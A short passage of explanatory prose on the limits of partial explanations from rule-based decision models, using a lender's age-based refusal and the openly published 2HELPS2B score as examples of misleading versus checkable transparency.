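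The explanation is faithful in that the lender refuses everyone who fits it. Zhong and colleagues point out that the lender could split its rule in two at age 20 without changing any decision, and the explanation would then be one of the model's rules. But the 19-year-old may conclude that waiting until 21 would help, when only a higher income would. The lender would add a notice that there may be other reasons for the refusal, but the notice doesn't tell the applicant that one of the stated conditions is irrelevant.

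Outsiders also can't check the whole model from partial explanations. A secret rule list is still a black box to people outside the company, even if each of them is told one true thing about it. The developers of 2HELPS2B published every item and its point value, so the hospitals in Texas could calculate the score from their own records and compare its predictions with what happened to their patients.
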